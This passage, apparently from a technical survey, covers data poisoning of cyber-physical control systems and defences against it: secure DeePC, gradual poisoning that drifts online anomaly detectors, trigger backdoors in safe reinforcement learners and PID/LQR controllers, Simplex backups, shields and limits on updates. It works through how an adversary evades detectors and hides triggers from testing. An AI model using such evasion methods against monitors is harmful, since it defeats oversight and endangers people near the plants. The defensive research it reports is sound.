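Once the commands have varied enough, the controller works out how each unprotected output depends on recent commands and protected outputs. It applies this relation to the old protected records to reconstruct the correct unprotected values. For example, if a cart's position changed from 0.20 to 0.25 metres in a tenth of a second, its average speed was 0.5 m/s, whatever the speed record contains. Comparing the reconstructed and stored values also exposes the attack. The controller then switches to ordinary DeePC with the repaired record and enforces every limit.

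Shinohara and colleagues prove that, after a finite time, the controller performs as well as one with an exact model of the plant and keeps to the same limits. The plant must be linear and noise-free, the old commands must have varied enough, and the protected outputs must determine the plant's full state. The controller must also be able to find commands that satisfy every limit, both at the switch and afterwards. Most importantly, the new measurements must be clean, because an adversary who can falsify live sensors as well as stored data could corrupt the repair.

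In simulations of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with a poisoned record of the cart's speed, a standard form of DeePC lost control in all 20 runs. A controller that used only the protected records followed its target but broke the speed limit about 5 and 15 seconds into the run. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the speed limit at the start, then stayed within all the limits. According to the theory, the commands in this example could take up to 39 steps, or 3.9 seconds, to become varied enough. A machine that could cause harm in that time would need another safeguard.

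### Detectors that learn from false data

Engineers often retrain anomaly detectors on recent data, because a plant's normal behaviour changes over time and an old detector may become useless. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an adversary could exploit this retraining. The adversary controls one sensor, knows how the detector works, and wants the detector to accept a particular false reading later, such as a low water level when a tank is full. Retraining uses only data that raised no alarm.

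That filter slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Suppose a detector's normal value starts at 1.0, it raises an alarm when a reading differs from normal by more than 0.2, and each retraining moves the normal value halfway towards the latest data. A sudden reading of 0.4 would raise an alarm. But if the adversary always reports a value 0.2 below the current normal value, each retraining lowers the normal value by 0.1. After four retrainings it is 0.6, and a reading of 0.4 no longer raises an alarm. If the alarm threshold is halved to 0.1, the adversary has to stay within 0.1 of normal and needs ten retrainings to reach the same point.

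Kravchik and colleagues tried to hide seven attacks, recorded or modelled on a water-treatment testbed, from a detector. When the detector examined two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven, using 1 to 11 stretches of false data for each. When it examined 30 readings at a time, the method still hid six, but needed 5 to 39 stretches for each.

In a later experiment, researchers attacked a simulated chemical plant, where the controllers' reactions to false readings can expose the attack or shut the plant down too soon. The adversary needed two extra learned models to predict these reactions. Without poisoning, the four attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts each. With poisoning, three raised none, and the fourth raised 71 just before the plant shut down, too late to be useful.

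Lowering the detector's alarm threshold was one effective defence. At the standard threshold, one gradual attack needed only one or two stretches of false data to succeed, however many readings the detector examined at a time. At half that threshold, the attack failed whenever the detector examined ten or more readings. On the testbed data, the threshold could be cut to a quarter of its standard value without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences also helped, though increasing the sequence length from 1 to 40 slightly lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 to 0.824.

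Running two detectors with different sequence lengths made poisoning harder still. In one test on artificial data, the adversary needed 8 stretches of false data to fool one detector, 5 to fool the other and 62 to fool both. It also matters whether the adversary knows which type of neural network the detector uses. False data designed for one type failed to conceal the attack from another type in all 70 tests, although it reduced that detector's error.

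The false-alarm results come from one testbed, and a stricter threshold may be less practical elsewhere. A detector that checks a car 20 times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would give about seven false alarms an hour. Requiring half a second of consecutive warnings would remove isolated false alarms, but at its starting speed the braking car travels more than 13 metres in that time.

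Other checks, such as the physical relations used to screen shared data from water plants, can avoid this kind of drift if engineers keep them fixed. But a detector that watches only how the plant responds to the commands it receives will not notice corrupted feedback gains.

### Errors that wait for a trigger

A backdoor causes an error only in particular conditions, so a component can pass ordinary tests and fail later. Jiang, Liu and Kong, in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), tested such attacks on reinforcement learners whose rewards combined a task with a safety rule. The adversary could alter the training process, for example by supplying a compromised simulator. With 2% of the training steps poisoned, their strongest attack that used a false sensor reading as the trigger gave these results:

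| Simulated task | Runs that broke the safety rule with the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 60.0% | 13.0% |
| Drive in a circle | 49.6% | 10.6% |
| Push a box | 97.8% | 26.8% |
| Press a button | 90.2% | 30.0% |

The contrast is large, but an engineer would probably reject a real machine that broke its safety rule in 10% to 30% of runs without the trigger. The attack also raised that rate in the button task, from 21% to 30% as the poisoned share grew from 0.5% to 2%.

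In another version, the trigger was an ordinary situation (being close to a hazard), so the adversary didn't have to interfere during operation. With 2% of the steps poisoned, between 37% and 99% of runs broke the safety rule, depending on the task. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing observed states with a model's predictions, but this misses attacks that change only the rewards. Checking rewards against sensor data could catch those attacks, though this is harder when rewards are infrequent during training.

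Controllers without a large neural network can also have backdoors. In *BADControl* (2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poisoned the data used to tune two classical types of controller, linear quadratic regulators and PID controllers. PID controllers respond to an error's current size, accumulated size and rate of change. Both types of poisoned controller drove normally but overreacted to disturbances that had a particular rhythm.

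In simulated adaptive cruise control, the trigger was a vehicle ahead that sped up and slowed down. With accelerations of up to 3 m/s², it caused a crash in 33% of tests with the PID controller and 78% with the regulator. At 5 m/s², every test ended in a crash. Clean controllers caused no crashes in the same tests. In a lane-keeping test, the trigger pushed up to 62% of the vehicle into the next lane, while a clean controller kept it in its own lane. The cruise-control attack also worked on small robots travelling at 1 m/s. Speed changes of 0.25 m/s caused collisions in half the trials, and changes of 0.5 m/s caused them in every trial.

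Average test error barely reflects such failures because the trigger is rare. Suppose a network that estimates distance is usually wrong by 0.40 metres, but a trigger in one of every 10,000 images makes it wrong by 50 metres. The average error rises only to about 0.405 metres, or not at all if the test set contains no triggered images.

A directed search can also miss the trigger. Burbano and colleagues used an existing tool to search for dangerous manoeuvres, running it 30 times for each controller. The tool found one crash with the PID controller and none with the regulator. At every step, it chose the action that most reduced the time to collision, but the gap had to widen first to trigger the backdoor.

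For a linear controller, engineers can check for this weakness by calculating how strongly the loop amplifies disturbances at every frequency. They need a trustworthy model of the plant, since a model fitted to the poisoned data could hide the weakness.

Burbano and colleagues tested regularisation as a defence. It reduced the peak amplification of the poisoned PID lane-keeping controller from about 2.5 times to 1.5, but left the cruise-control regulator at about 5.2 times. They also propose a method for designing regulators that limits peak amplification for every data set within a stated distance of the recorded one. This guarantee holds only if the engineer correctly bounds how much the adversary could have changed each value.

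### A verified backup controller

Because detection can fail, some designs limit the consequences of a learned component's errors. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, a simple, verified controller takes over from a more capable but unverified one when the system approaches an unsafe region.

In the example plant, a monitor could check the condition used earlier to verify a network, $|1.2x_k + u_k| \le 0.4$, before each step. It would apply the learned command if it meets the condition and the backup command $-0.9x_k$ otherwise, so the state stays within its limit of 0.5 whatever the learned component outputs. With the gain error of 0.6 that failed the earlier safety check, the learned controller would take a state of 0.45 to 0.405 before any disturbance. The monitor would reject that command, and the backup would take the state to 0.135. This also works against a backdoor,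 because the monitor checks the command and doesn't need to detect the trigger.

The monitor, backup, state measurement, actuator and plant model must all remain trustworthy. In the earlier example of poisoned design data, the plant's coefficient appeared to be −0.8 and the engineer chose a gain of −1.1. At a state of 0.3, a monitor using that false model would predict a next state of 0.09 and accept the command, but the real plant would move to 0.69.

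Protection is also harder when the monitor has to rely on perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup for self-driving cars that detects obstacles from laser measurements using a fixed geometric method instead of a neural network. The method provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This sets a maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. The proof assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car.

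An earlier version of this system could brake unnecessarily for obstacles in neighbouring lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduce such braking by letting the safety system use the learned lane detector. The safety system then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away.

They allow this because the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's outputs. They prohibit the safety system from using any learned output that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then affect both the detector and its backup.

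If the lane detector and obstacle detector fail at the same time, a safety system that uses the lane detector is riskier than one that ignores it. Suppose a lane error has a 10% chance of causing a system failure and a 40% chance of corrupting the safety system, while a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing a system failure. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the probability of system failure when both detectors are wrong is then 10% if the safety system ignores the lane detector, 28% if it uses the detector, and 55% if there is no safety system.

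The proof covers missed obstacles only while lane detection is correct. In the driving simulation, the same trained model produces both outputs, so an adversary who corrupts its training could affect both. Poisoning therefore makes it more likely that both fail together than independent faults would.

A backup designed for the worst case can also restrict normal driving. At 72 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, even with no reaction delay. Burbano and colleagues tested cruise controllers at following distances of 15 and 20 metres. A backup designed for the vehicle ahead stopping instantly would intervene at those distances even without an attack.

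### Shields and their failure probability

A shield checks each action that a reinforcement learner proposes and replaces any that are too risky. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to perform a task and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. Before each task action, the shield estimates the probability of failure if the machine takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is too high for that step's risk budget, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

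Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$ if the step budgets add up to no more than $\varepsilon$ and the backup's initial failure probability is below $\varepsilon$. However, those two risks can add up. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 2%, each of two steps has a budget of 1%, and the first step has an unavoidable failure risk of 1.9%. If the machine survives, the shield could still allow a second action with a risk of 0.9%, giving a total of about 2.8%. A bound that covers this case is

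$$P(\text{failure}) \le V_0 + \sum_t \varepsilon_t,$$

where $V_0$ is the backup's initial failure probability and $\varepsilon_t$ is the budget at step $t$. Following the backup leaves the expected risk unchanged, while each permitted task action can add at most its budget.

This bound holds for any task policy, including a poisoned one, but it depends on the backup policy and the risk estimates. If the shield learns these from the same corrupted data as the task policy, it may label dangerous actions as safe.

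Accurate estimates can require an enormous amount of data. When the shield learns how the environment behaves, Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee requires it to try each action in each state a number of times that grows with

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|,$$

where $H$ is how many steps ahead it must look, $\varepsilon'$ is the permitted estimation error and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, 10 steps and an error of 0.05%, this is 40 billion trials of each action in each state, before constants and a logarithmic factor.

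In simulations of small tasks, the learned shields met their safety targets in almost every case. The exceptions were mainly in tasks with more states. For tasks with camera images, the shield uses a learned world model to estimate risk, so a poisoned world model could undermine the shield.

The loss of performance depends on the shield's design. In one task with a 99% safety target, a shield given the exact dynamics earned an average reward of 26.3, with 99.7% of runs safe. Another method given the same dynamics earned 19.0, with 98.5% of runs safe. Goodall and Belardinelli note that dividing the allowed risk equally between steps is usually too cautious. Subtracting only the immediate risk of each action leaves more of the allowed risk for later steps.

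### Limits on updates

Engineers can also limit how far or how fast a learning component changes. The gain in the example plant is safe between 0.4 and 2.0, and starts at 0.9. If each update can change it by at most 0.01, an adversary needs at least 50 updates to push it to the lower limit. A check against a trusted reference every 20 updates would catch the drift after a change of no more than 0.2.

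The adversary must not be able to alter the reference or the program that enforces the limit. If the reference is the previous version, each small change can pass while the total keeps growing, as in the poisoned anomaly detector. A limit on the total change prevents this. If that detector's normal value could never fall below 0.7 without a person's approval, the false reading of 0.4 would still raise an alarm.

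The same limits delay a legitimate response when the plant really changes. Suppose a new load raises the plant's coefficient from 1.2 to 2.0. With the old gain, the loop factor becomes 1.1, so deviations grow. The gain has to rise to at least 1.2 for the plant to stay within its limit under every permitted disturbance. At 0.01 per update, that takes 30 updates. Even if the controller updates after every step, a constant push of 0.1 takes the state from zero past 0.5 on the fifth step.

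With a limit of 0.1 per update, the gain reaches 1.2 after three updates, and the plant stays safe under the same push. But an adversary could then drive the original gain to its lower limit in five updates instead of 50. More frequent checks would help, but they would have to distinguish a real change in the plant from a false one.

A verified backup does not necessarily solve this problem, because its proof may apply only to the old plant. With a coefficient of 2.0, the original backup's gain of 0.9 would not stabilize the plant. A gain of 1.6 would keep the plant safe before and after the change, with loop factors of −0.4 and 0.4, but its commands would be about 78% larger than the original backup's for the same deviation.
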